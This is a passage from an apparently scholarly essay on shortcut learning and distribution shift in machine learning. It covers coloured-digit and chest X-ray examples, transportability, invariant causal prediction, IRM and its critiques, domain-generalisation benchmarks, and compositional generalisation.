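| Only shape right | 1,125 | 6,750 |
| Only colour right | 2,125 | 250 |
| Both wrong | 375 | 2,250 |

When shape and colour disagree in training, colour is right in 2,125 of 3,250 cases (65%). The most accurate rule on the training data is therefore to follow colour every time, even for a network that recognises every digit perfectly. That rule scores 85% in training but 10% in the test, while following shape would score 75% in both.

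The networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained came close to this, averaging 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. The training score is above 85%, probably because the networks memorised some of the randomly flipped labels, and the test score suggests that they used shape a little. Networks trained on the same images without colour scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test.

A network that uses a shortcut will not necessarily fail in a new environment. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, worked out exact conditions for a simple classifier with one stable feature and one shortcut. The classifier follows the shortcut if the shortcut is right more often in training than the stable feature. It then does worse than the stable feature in a new environment only if the shortcut is right less often than the stable feature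 there, and worse than guessing only if the shortcut is right less than half the time. If colour had been right 78% of the time in the test, following it would have been the better choice.

More training data does not prevent shortcut learning in Li's model. Suppose a learner chooses between the two rules by their accuracy on n training examples. Li proves that it picks the shortcut with probability at least 1 − exp(−nΔ²/8), where Δ is twice the difference in accuracy. For the coloured digits, Δ is 0.2, so with 1,000 examples this probability is at least 99.3%.

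The flipped labels are essential to the example. Li also proves that if the stable feature is always right, the classifier gives the shortcut some weight but makes no mistakes in any environment. That result may not apply to photographs of cows and camels, even though people can usually tell the two apart without error, because both features in Li's model are equally easy to read. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a shortcut is often simpler than the stable feature, as a green background is simpler than the shape of a cow, and that training tends to favour simple solutions.

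### Shortcuts in working systems

A well-documented early case comes from radiology. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on X-rays from both sources and from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The scores below give the chance that a network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

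| Trained on | Tested on both together | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |
| Mount Sinai | | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| NIH | | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |

The clearest harm from the shortcut was that it made the network trained on both hospitals look much better than it was. Its score of 0.931 came largely from comparing patients at Mount Sinai with patients at the NIH, and ranking patients by hospital without looking at the X-rays would have scored 0.861. Within either hospital, the network was about as good as one trained there alone. People often cite its fall to 0.815 in Indiana as the harm done by the shortcut, but the other two networks scored even lower there, which suggests that the fall is not a good measure of that harm. The Indiana estimates are rough, because only 39 of the images showed pneumonia.

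Zech and colleagues supported this explanation with two further experiments. In the first, a network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images, so the images contained enough information to identify their source. In the second, they controlled the rate of pneumonia at each hospital in new training samples. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, it did better on images from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana.

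The same study fits poorly with the sparse shift hypothesis, because a change of hospital altered the patients, the rate of disease and the way of producing labels all at once. The average patient was 63 at Mount Sinai, 47 at the NIH and 50 in Indiana. Curators in Indiana labelled the radiologists' reports by hand, while the NIH and Mount Sinai labels came from two different language-processing programs.

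Recent image models still learn shortcuts, including some that people can't see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and file compression leave in pixels. They recompressed the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with 22 different settings and randomly assigned one setting to each category. Each image received its category's setting with a chosen probability and a random setting otherwise. A strong link between setting and category reduced the trained network's accuracy on the original test images but raised it on test images with the same link. A weak link did no noticeable harm. Since the subjects of the photographs had not changed, the strong link must have caused the changes in accuracy.

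The correlations already in ImageNet are weak, but those between cameras and subjects can be stronger. Photographs of football, for instance, tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues took three samples of 6.4 million captioned images from the web, one with the natural correlations, one with stronger correlations and one with weaker ones. The network trained on the strongest correlations was the most affected by the type of camera and the worst at recognising subjects. These controlled experiments used fairly small networks, so they are better evidence of how the shortcut arises than of how much it harms the largest models.

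Models that combine images with text can rely on shortcuts in the question. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, put yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to eight models with publicly available weights. One of them, MedGemma-27B-text, received no images. On a set of questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, higher than the multimodal models that used the image. On another set, where the right answer was "yes" for 650 of 1,400 questions, it scored 46.4%. It had a strong tendency to answer "yes", and "yes" was correct less often in the second set, much as in label shift. LLaVA-Med-7B received the images but answered "yes" to every question.

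Lotfinia and colleagues also kept the question fixed and replaced the X-ray with another patient's, for which the right answer was the opposite. Four systems used the image but still repeated about half of their previously correct answers. A model that misreads many X-rays would do the same, so this doesn't prove that they relied on shortcuts. The study also did not include the strongest closed models. *RoentMod* (2025), which edits real X-rays to add or change findings, suggests that a model trained to detect many diseases may also take a shortcut by using one disease as a stand-in for another that often accompanies it.

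### Carrying results from one population to another

If a shift changes only some mechanisms, what is known about the others should still hold. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, turned this idea into a method they call transportability. The analyst draws the causal graph that the two populations share and adds an arrow from a "selection" variable into every variable whose mechanism might differ between them. Variables without such an arrow are assumed to have the same mechanism in both populations. The analyst then uses the rules of the do-calculus to determine whether the result from one population, combined with observations from the other, is enough to work out the effect in that other population.

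Their main example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older. With some invented figures, it might look like this:

| | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated | Share of Los Angeles | Share of New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 80% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| 50 and over | 40% | 50% | 30% | 60% |

In Los Angeles, treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 68%, and treating no one gives 57%, so the treatment adds 11 percentage points. The only selection arrow points to age, which means that people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities. The result for New York is then

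P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z), summed over the age groups z,

where the star marks probabilities in New York. The trial provides the first factor and a New York census the second. Treating everyone there gives 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 56%, and treating no one gives 54%, so the treatment adds only 2 points. New York does not need a trial of its own.

The right formula depends on the causal graph as well as the figures. Suppose the two rows stand for levels of language skill instead of age. Skill does not affect recovery, but it is related to age, which does. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and people just acquire the skill at different ages, reweighting is a mistake, and the right answer for New York is the original 11 points. The table would not show this if nobody had recorded age. If Z is instead a biological marker that the treatment itself changes, the weights must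 come from P*(z | x) under the assumptions of Pearl and Bareinboim's example. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that knowing which mechanisms differ is more demanding than knowing the graph for one population. If every variable might have a different mechanism, no findings from one population can be applied to the other.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2024), in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, applied the method to classifiers. They found that a network usually reduces its input to a smaller set of features, which may not transfer even if the full input would. Suppose 90% of people with only risk factor A develop a disease, but only 20% of people with only B do. If the two groups were equally common in training, a network that just counts risk factors would learn a probability of 55% for people with exactly one. In a new population where nine out of ten such people have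 B, the correct probability is 27%. This is covariate shift, and the mechanism of the disease has not changed, but the network can't correct its prediction because it has discarded which risk factor each person has.

### Shifts that are not interventions

Some shifts fit premise 2 badly because they come from the way people collect data. If someone tosses two fair coins many times and keeps only the tosses with at least one head, the second coin always shows heads when the first shows tails, but only half the time when the first shows heads. The coins are dependent in the kept tosses, although nobody has changed how either one falls. Schölkopf and colleagues note that selecting cases by a common effect can alter both P(cause) and P(effect | cause). Pearl and Bareinboim's paper covers differences that arise in nature and sets aside those that researchers create by sampling.

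*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) includes a version of the coloured digits in which selection links colour to label. Each digit gets a random colour, and the chance of keeping an image depends on whether its colour matches its label. As in the original, the link varies across environments. But if shape determines the label exactly, P(Y | X) is the same in every environment, so this is covariate shift.

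The premise that distribution shifts are changes in causal mechanisms is hard to extend to changes in sampling. We can add a variable for whether a case entered the dataset and treat a new sampling rule as a change in its mechanism, but the learner is trained only on the cases that entered. Its data are therefore conditioned on that variable, and the causal account distinguishes conditioning on a variable from intervening on it.

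Selection of this kind may have misled researchers during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, most published papers on detecting the disease from X-rays took their images of patients without COVID-19 from a collection of children aged one to five. If the COVID-19 patients were adults, a network could have scored well by telling adults from children.

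A new environment may also contain different variables. A hospital might start using a new test, or patients might arrive with a disease the network has no label for. These changes can't be modeled as interventions, because an intervention replaces an equation in the old model and here there is no equation to replace. Pearl and Bareinboim's definition requires the two populations to share a causal graph, and their paper doesn't cover harder structural differences, such as an arrow that changes direction.

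In other cases the mechanism stays the same, but the new inputs lie outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of cases that have non-zero probability under it. If all the Austrian weather stations were below 2,000 metres, the training data would contain no temperatures at 3,000. The physics does not change at that height, but knowing that altitude causes temperature is not enough to work out the curve there. Extending a straight line might give the right temperatures, but that depends on the shape of the relation, not on which variable is the cause. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that even within the support, a network trained on limited data may fit well where examples were common and poorly where they were rare, and a covariate shift can make the rare cases common.

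Too little data can also lead a network to learn a shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues note that when a network has more weights than training examples, many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and training tends to pick a simple one. If the stable feature is reliable but complicated, more examples from the same environments might lead the network to learn it. With the coloured digits, more examples would only make the network more certain to rely on colour.

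## Training for invariance, and whether causal predictors transfer better

In the coloured digits, colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. That difference suggests that colour may be an unreliable predictor, but ordinary training can't use it, because it pools the images and discards the record of which environment each one came from. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers often discard this kind of record on purpose. MNIST's handwritten digits, for example, came from different writers working under different conditions, and the dataset's creators shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers.

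If mechanisms stay the same when other things change, one remedy is to keep the data from each environment separate and rely only on relations that hold in all of them. Researchers call a predictor invariant if its relation to the target is the same in every environment considered.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure. They assume that the environments differ through interventions on any variables except the target, Y, and in the main version that no hidden confounder influences Y. The probability of Y given its direct causes is then the same everywhere. The procedure has three steps:

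1. List every possible set of candidate variables, including the empty set.
2. For each set, fit a prediction of Y and test whether the fitted weights and the size of the remaining errors are the same in every environment. Discard the set if they differ.
3. Report only the variables that belong to every surviving set.

The chain in which X₁ affects Y and Y affects X₂ shows why the last step matters. Suppose that the variance of X₁ is 10 in one environment and 20 in another, and that nothing else differs. With plenty of data, the best predictions and their average squared errors are as follows:

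| Variables used | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Same in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | error 20 | error 30 | No |
| X₁ | X₁, error 10 | X₁, error 10 | Yes |
| X₂ | 0.952 X₂, error 0.952 | 0.968 X₂, error 0.968 | No |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂, error 0.91 | 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂, error 0.91 | Yes |

Two sets survive, but the pair does so only because nothing disturbed the mechanism of X₂ in these environments. X₁ is the only variable in both sets, so the procedure correctly returns X₁.

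The procedure's guarantee is easy to prove. The true set of direct causes is one of the candidate sets, so if the test wrongly rejects a valid set at most 5% of the time, it keeps the true set at least 95% of the time. Whenever it does, every variable the procedure reports is a direct cause. The user doesn't need to know which variables differ between the environments.

The drawback is that the procedure often returns no variables. With a single environment, the empty set always passes, so no variable is common to all the sets that pass. Peters and colleagues give an example from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more when researchers had knocked out other genes, which rules out the empty set. After they accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant. The procedure will therefore return either the second gene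 or nothing, depending on which other sets pass.

The procedure also has trouble with the data that neural networks usually receive. The number of sets doubles with each variable, so 20 variables give more than a million. The variables must also be plausible causes, which single pixels are not. And if the noise in Y changes between environments, every set can fail, as in Arjovsky and colleagues' version of the chain. There, the noise in Y doubles along with the variance of X₁, so even the prediction from X₁ has a larger error in one environment than in the other.

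### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, was Arjovsky and colleagues' answer to these problems. They divide the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. Write Rᵉ for the average error in environment e. The objective is to

minimise Σ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), summed over the training environments, on condition that w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in each environment separately.

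The condition removes colour. If Φ passes on the colour, no single w is best in both environments, because colour is 80% reliable in one and 90% reliable in the other. If Φ passes on only the shape, the same w is best in both. For the usual measures of error, the condition requires the average of Y given the features to be the same in every environment, but allows the noise around that average to vary.

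Meeting the condition exactly would require finding the best classifier for every environment each time Φ changes. The practical version treats the whole network as Φ, multiplies its output by a dummy number w, and replaces the condition with a penalty:

minimise Σ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (the derivative of Rᵉ(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

The derivative is zero when scaling all the network's outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the error in environment e. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

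For example, suppose the labels and colours are coded as +1 and −1, and error is half the squared difference between output and label. If a network outputs 0.7 times the colour, that multiple is too high where colour is 80% reliable (the best is 0.6) and too low where it is 90% reliable (the best is 0.8). The derivatives are 0.07 and −0.07, so the penalty is 0.0098 times λ. A network that outputs 0.5 times the shape has larger errors but no penalty in either environment, so its total of error and penalty is lower once λ exceeds about 25.

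On the coloured digits, IRM reached 66.9% accuracy in the test, down slightly from 70.8% in training. Ordinary training reached only 17.1% in the test, and a network that never saw colour reached 73.0%, so the penalty had removed most of the reliance on colour.

The comparison was not quite fair, though. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021), the IRM team tried random settings for IRM and chose the best network using results that included the test environment, but picked the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily. Someone preparing for an unknown environment has no test results to choose by. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random settings for each method, IRM still had a much lower test error than ordinary training. But if they had chosen among the IRM networks by results in the training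 environments, they would have picked one that did worse in the test than always answering zero.

### Trading accuracy for protection

Ignoring a shortcut makes a predictor less accurate wherever the shortcut still works. To measure this loss in the chain, suppose that a new environment adds a constant s to X₂ and changes nothing else. A predictor that weights X₂ by b and X₁ by 1 − b then has an average squared error of 10(1 − b)² + b²(1 + s²).

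| Weight on X₂ | No shift | Shift of 3.3 | Shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 (ordinary training) | 0.9 | 10 | 84 |
| 0.45 (a compromise) | 3.2 | 5.5 | 24 |
| 0 (direct cause only) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Using only the direct cause beats ordinary training when the shift exceeds √11, or about 3.3, which is more than three times the standard deviation of the noise in X₂. The compromise is the best choice for someone who expects shifts of at most 3.3, because it has the smallest worst-case error over that range.

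Rothenhäusler and colleagues proposed anchor regression, which finds compromises of this kind for linear models. It adds a penalty on the part of the error that varies with the environment. The weight of the penalty determines how large a shift the predictor guards against, relative to the shifts in the training data.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) examines several alternatives to IRM. One of them, risk extrapolation, penalises the variance of the error across environments. In the coloured digits, following colour gives error rates of 20% and 10%, while following shape gives 25% in both, so a strong enough penalty favours shape. But equal errors don't always indicate a stable relation. When the noise in Y rises from 10 to 20, the predictor based on the direct cause has errors of 10 and 20, while one trained on both the cause and the effect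 has errors of 0.92 and 0.96, so risk extrapolation would favour the predictor that relies on the effect.

### How many environments are enough

Rosenfeld and colleagues asked when IRM finds the right predictor, given unlimited data from each environment. In their model, each example has invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and environmental features, whose relation to the label differs between environments. If the input is a linear function of these features, the best solution to the IRM objective uses only the invariant ones when there are more environments than environmental features. With too few environments, it also uses environmental features.

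For example, suppose the label is +1 or −1 and there are two shortcuts, brightness and background, with the same amount of noise. In one environment their average values are 3 and 1 times the label, and in another 1 and 3 times. Neither relation is stable, but the sum of the two shortcuts averages 4 times the label in both environments, so it looks invariant. IRM will use the sum because it reduces the error. In a new environment where both averages are −2 times the label, the sum averages −4 times the label and so points to the wrong label. A third training environment where both averages equal the label would have shown that the sum isn't invariant.

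Photographs may contain thousands of environmental features, but most datasets come from only a few environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had also found that the number of environments their own guarantee requires grows with the size of the problem. They called this result pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They could not extend the guarantee to non-linear networks.

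For the non-linear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant but isn't. They treat each example's environmental features as a point in space and draw a ball around the centre of each training environment. The predictor uses only invariant features inside the balls, but uses the same shortcuts as ordinary training everywhere else. With 1,000 environmental features and balls 22% wider than the typical distance of an example from its centre, fewer than one training example in ten trillion falls outside, so the IRM penalty is almost zero. But if a new environment is centred far enough from all the balls, nearly every example in it falls outside. If the shortcuts are also strongly reversed there, the predictor is wrong at least about 97.5% of the time. The same construction works against risk extrapolation.

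Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM and its alternatives fundamentally do not improve on ordinary training in this setting. That seems too strong as a prediction about real networks. Like the causal hierarchy theorem, their result shows that a bad solution exists, not that training will find it. A predictor that changes its rule at the edge of a ball would also be odd for a network to learn. Still, the result does show that a near-perfect score on the IRM objective does not guarantee invariance.

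A truly invariant predictor would be reliable in new environments under certain conditions. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves that a classifier performs as well as possible in a new environment if it ignores every non-causal factor and has the lowest possible error in training, and if all values of the causal factors in the new environment also appeared in training. The proof assumes that the mechanisms producing the image and the label stay fixed.

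### What the practical penalty misses

Even when there are enough environments, the practical penalty can favour the wrong predictor. Kamath and colleagues reduced the coloured digits to two yes-or-no inputs, shape and colour, and changed the error rates. Shape was now wrong 10% of the time everywhere, and colour was wrong 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments and 90% in the test. They worked out the best predictor under each objective exactly, so chance in training played no part. The test errors, again as half the squared difference, were:

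| Predictor | Test error |
|---|---|
| Ideal IRM (shape only) | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 0.28 |
| Practical IRM with a very strong penalty | 0.38 |
| Always answering zero | 0.50 |

The penalty fails here because it measures only whether scaling all the outputs together would help. Practical IRM learns to output about 0.96 when shape and colour agree and 0.29, in the direction of the shape, when they disagree. The correct values in the two training environments are 0.95 and 0.93 when they agree, and 0.38 and 0.50 when they disagree. Its outputs are too high when shape and colour agree and too low when they disagree, and the two errors cancel in the derivative. Extra environments don't help if colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each of them.

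The damage is to the predictors' confidence, not their accuracy. All three trained predictors in the table follow shape whenever shape and colour disagree, so each is right 90% of the time in the test. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with the same error rates, IRM did about as well as ordinary training rather than worse.

Limited data also cause a problem, because in a random sample even a stable feature will look slightly more reliable in one environment than in another. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRM finds the right predictor and changed the error rates by half a percentage point or less, as sampling might. When they required the penalty to be exactly zero, the solution was a predictor that always outputs zero. A moderate λ avoids this, but they knew of no principled way to choose it.

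### Benchmarks of domain generalisation

Domain generalisation is the task of training in some environments and doing well in unseen ones. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the IRM paper, built a benchmark for it from several image collections and compared many methods under realistic conditions. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt summarise the outcome by saying that no special method, including IRM and risk extrapolation, systematically beat ordinary training. Josh Gardner and colleagues later found much the same for data in tables.

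Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly tried to explain this result. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue that the theory behind the special methods assumes many, varied environments, which benchmarks don't provide. They identify two necessary conditions for success. The predictor must be optimal in every training environment, and its representation must keep all the input's information about the causal factors. A method that pushes a network to make its features similar across environments can violate the second condition by discarding causal information along with the shortcuts.

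Vuong and colleagues use the same idea to explain why ensembles have beaten both ordinary training and the special methods by a large margin. An ensemble combines several networks, or averages the weights of one network from different points in its training. They argue that this helps the representation keep causal information. Their own method, which aligns features across environments while trying to preserve that information, did best in all their experiments. So it is possible to improve on ordinary training, even though the earlier methods failed to.

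Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, found that penalties with the same purpose can have quite different effects. In their simplest model, the weight that a single feature ends up with is

max(0, a − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ).

Here a is how well the feature predicts the label, γ is how much that relation varies across environments, μ and m are constants of the training set-up, and λ₂ and λ₄ are the strengths of two kinds of penalty. Without a penalty, a shortcut with a = 0.5, γ = 1, μ = 0.1 and m = 1 has a weight of 0.4. Raising λ₂ to 2.4 reduces the weight to zero, while raising λ₄ to 2.4 only reduces it to 0.12, and no finite λ₄ brings it to zero. A stable feature has γ = 0, so neither penalty affects its weight.

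This suggests that some methods could remove a shortcut without harming stable features. Small controlled experiments, including one with handwritten digits, supported the predictions. However, γ is hard to know. Wang and colleagues note that a limited number of training environments does not determine how sensitive each feature is to the environment unless one adds causal or other structural assumptions.

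Data from more environments can help ordinary training too. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a bound in which each environment needs fewer examples as the number of environments grows, though never fewer than a fixed minimum. The bound on the error in a new environment also includes a term for how much that environment differs from the training ones, and more examples from the training environments do not reduce this term.

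### Causal features in sixteen prediction tasks

A method such as IRM might fail because it doesn't find the causal features, even if those features would transfer well. Nastl and Hardt tested this by choosing the features themselves. They used 16 classification tasks from existing datasets, such as predicting whether someone is unemployed, votes or has diabetes, or whether a patient will die in hospital. For each one they sorted the available features with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. This is how they sorted some of the features for diabetes, where the environments were racial groups:

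| Group | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The feature almost certainly affects the target, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue | Sex, education, marital status, past smoking |
| Arguably causal | All causal features, plus those that plausibly affect the target or that both affect it and respond to it | Obesity, diet, alcohol, current smoking |
| Anti-causal | The target almost certainly affects the feature, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue | High blood pressure, heart disease, stroke |

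The study compared the feature sets by training about 42,000 models of many types and choosing among them by accuracy in the training environments. In all 16 tasks, models using every available feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, both inside and outside those environments. Models using the arguably causal features came next, ahead of those using the causal features.

In 7 tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less in a new environment with all the features than with only the causal ones. The causal features had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the model simply predicted the most common outcome. A smaller drop was therefore rarely a reason to accept the causal features' lower accuracy. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks that had anti-causal features.

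In the eight tasks with enough training environments, IRM, risk extrapolation and three other causal methods never outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified any causes in only one of six tasks.

Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random sets of features for each task, in case they had sorted some features wrongly. Almost none did significantly better than using all the features. The exceptions all came from the task of predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, where leaving out the skill that the question tests improved accuracy in new environments. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so the exceptions don't support selecting causal features.

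### Why the other features help

The guarantee for causal predictors assumes that the data include all the direct causes, and these datasets surely don't. When a direct cause is missing, a non-causal feature can make a predictor more stable as well as more accurate. In the drug example, hypertension did not affect survival, but adding it corrected a network that had used only the treatment as input.

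The strict selection also left the models with very few features. For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt classed only 5 of 7,491 features as causal, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the models with causal features did little more than give the most common answer. The comparison with arguably causal features is fairer, since that set has 1,445 features for hospital mortality. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the drop in accuracy on transfer with those features was indistinguishable from the drop with all features.

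Variables caused by the target can also stay useful when the mechanisms that produce them change. In the coloured digits, colour predicts the label better than shape does as long as it agrees with the label more than 75% of the time, so it could become much less reliable and still be the better guide. The diabetes task may be similar. High blood pressure could be a stronger sign of diabetes in one group than in another and still be worth using in both.

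Nastl and Hardt suggest another reason. The environments may differ mainly in how common each kind of person is, while people with the same recorded features have the same chance of each outcome everywhere. This is covariate shift over all the features, so the most accurate rule in one environment is also the most accurate in the others. Flexible models can often approximate that rule on tabular data, so giving them more features helps.

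Sometimes the causal mechanism changes. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but helped much less in California. If the effect of class size depends on things nobody recorded, a predictor based on class size won't transfer, even though class size is a cause.

### Worst case and average

Supporters of causal prediction can reply that their guarantee concerns worst-case error, not average accuracy. If the data include every direct cause of Y and the mechanism that produces Y stays fixed, the causal predictor has the smallest possible worst-case error over all interventions on the features, however large. Nastl and Hardt accept this theorem and question only how often its assumptions hold. In their simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy in new environments only when the shift was strong.

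The choice between the two aims depends on how often large shifts happen and how much harm they do. Suppose someone uses the digit classifier mostly in environments like the training ones, where colour gives the right answer 85% of the time, and occasionally in the reversed one, where it does so 10% of the time. Following colour gives higher average accuracy than following shape if less than about 13% of the images come from the reversed environment. Following shape is still better for a user who can't accept being wrong nine times out of ten in any environment.

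A benchmark with only mild shifts therefore can't show the benefit of a causal predictor. A rough way to check whether a benchmark is suitable is to compare models' accuracy in the training environments with their accuracy in the new ones. If the new environments reversed important shortcuts, the models that relied most on those shortcuts would tend to score highest in training and lowest in the test. Zheng notes that earlier experiments found the opposite, and that accuracy in the training environments was a good guide to accuracy in new ones. Where that pattern holds, a benchmark mostly tests how well a model fits the data under modest changes, and ordinary training should do well.

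This reply preserves the theorem but weakens the causal argument as an explanation of everyday failures. If the 16 tasks are typical of tabular data, models lose accuracy in new environments for reasons that switching to causal features would not fix. Premise 4, that doing well under interventions requires causal information, is then more plausible for large or varied interventions than for the differences between one state or hospital and another.

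Nastl and Hardt think supporters of causal methods should now produce real datasets on which those methods perform best, and they suggest some places to look. One is predicting deaths from pneumonia among patients outside hospital. If a feature predicts survival in hospital records only because it leads doctors to treat the patient more intensively, it would no longer predict survival among patients at home. Another is predicting deaths in a hospital after it changes its record-keeping system. They also mention promising results for a newer causal method on photographs of wild animals.

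## Novel combinations as interventions

In the coloured digits, every combination of shape and colour occurred in training, and only their frequencies changed in the test. Premise 3 concerns a harder case, in which a network meets combinations that never occurred in training. The premise treats each new combination as the result of an intervention.

### What counts as a new combination

Suppose that each input x comes with a list of factors z, such as the type of bird in a photograph and the type of background. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, define the problem by two conditions:

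- The process that turns factors into inputs stays the same, so P(x | z) does not change.
- Every value of every factor occurs in training, but some of the combinations met in use do not. Those combinations lie outside the training support.

Compositional generalisation is correct performance on new combinations of elements that each appeared in training. In the main example, the training photographs show waterbirds on water and landbirds on both land and water, and the test adds waterbirds on land. A waterbird on a type of background that never appeared in training would be a different problem.

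Low training error does not guarantee that a model will handle the missing combination correctly. Training can only make the model match the true distribution on the support of the training data, so the model may produce anything elsewhere (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025, *Learning by Analogy*).

Researchers apply the term to at least three kinds of task:

- new combinations of features, such as the purple cauliflower;
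- new arrangements of objects, such as a street with two traffic signals when every earlier street had one;
- new compositions of functions or instructions, such as obeying "jump twice" after learning "jump" and "run twice".

### The causal reading of an unseen pair

European swans are white and Australian ones are black, so "white" and "swan" are dependent in a collection of photographs from Europe. Atzmon and colleagues use this example to explain how an attribute and an object become confounded. In their model, the attribute produces one set of visual features, the object produces another, and the two sets together produce the image. The same mechanisms would produce an image of an unseen pair if someone set the attribute and the object independently.

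Their classifier uses this model to estimate, for each possible pair, how probable the image would be if someone had set that pair, and chooses the pair with the highest probability. An ordinary classifier estimates P(object | image) instead, which depends on how often each object had each attribute in training.

A small case shows how a network can confuse two factors. Suppose it must say whether an image shows a cube or a sphere, and the training set contains only red cubes and blue spheres. Here are four rules it might learn, with their answers on all four combinations:

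| Answer "cube" if the thing is | Red cube | Blue sphere | Red sphere | Blue cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flat-sided | right | right | right | right |
| red | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| red or flat-sided | right | right | wrong | right |
| red and flat-sided | right | right | right | wrong |

All four rules classify the training data perfectly. Data from several environments would not help if they all contained only red cubes and blue spheres. Even if cubes made up 90% of one environment and 10% of another, colour would still predict the label perfectly in both, so nothing would lead a method such as invariant risk minimisation to discard it. Adding red spheres to the training set would rule out the second and third rules, but only blue cubes can distinguish the fourth rule from the first.

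The causal reading explains why the rule based on colour fails: the intervention cuts the link between colour and shape. But it does not explain how a network could find the right rule from the training images, because all four rules fit those images.

The notation can hide this gap. Atzmon and colleagues' central equation is

P(x | do(attribute = a, object = o)) = P(x | a, o).

In the drug example, seeing and doing led to different predictions because hidden resistance affected survival. Here nothing hidden affects both the factors and the image, so setting the two factors leads to the same prediction as observing them. If a pair occurred in training, we can estimate the right-hand side from its images, but an unseen pair has no images, and using do() notation doesn't provide them.

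Another assumption in their model fills the gap: the features of an attribute do not depend on the object, and vice versa. For example, purple looks much the same on a cauliflower as on a cabbage. Training therefore penalises representations of the attribute that vary with the object, and representations of the object that vary with the attribute. On computer-generated images of three shapes in eight colours, with half of the 24 pairs held out of training, this approach recognised 47% of images of unseen pairs, compared with 26% for a simpler model without separate features.

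The assumption is not always true. Atzmon and colleagues note that white wine is actually yellow. A system that had learned how "white" affects appearance from white cauliflowers would expect the wine to look like milk. Atzmon and colleagues also note that a small bear is larger than a large bird, and they doubt that words such as "cute" or "comfortable" refer to any distinct process that produces features in an image.

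### Two treatments that have never been given together

The same gap appears in experiments, even when there is no confounding. Suppose that randomised trials find that treatment A alone raises some outcome by 1 and that treatment B alone also raises it by 1. Nobody has ever received both. The outcome might follow the equation

Y ← A + B + cAB + noise,

where A and B are 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for people who don't. The last term matters only when someone gets both. If c is 0, the joint effect is 2. If c is −2, the treatments cancel and the joint effect is 0, and if c is 3, it is 5. All three models fit the trials perfectly.

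They also have the same causal graph, with arrows from A to Y and from B to Y, since a graph leaves out the form of the equations. So a researcher with the correct graph and experimental data on each treatment alone could still not know what the two treatments do together.

Additivity would settle the question, because it sets c to 0. Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf (2025), in *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models*, note that many drug combinations have roughly additive effects when no specific mechanism makes the drugs interact. Someone has to know or assume this fact about pharmacology before using it.

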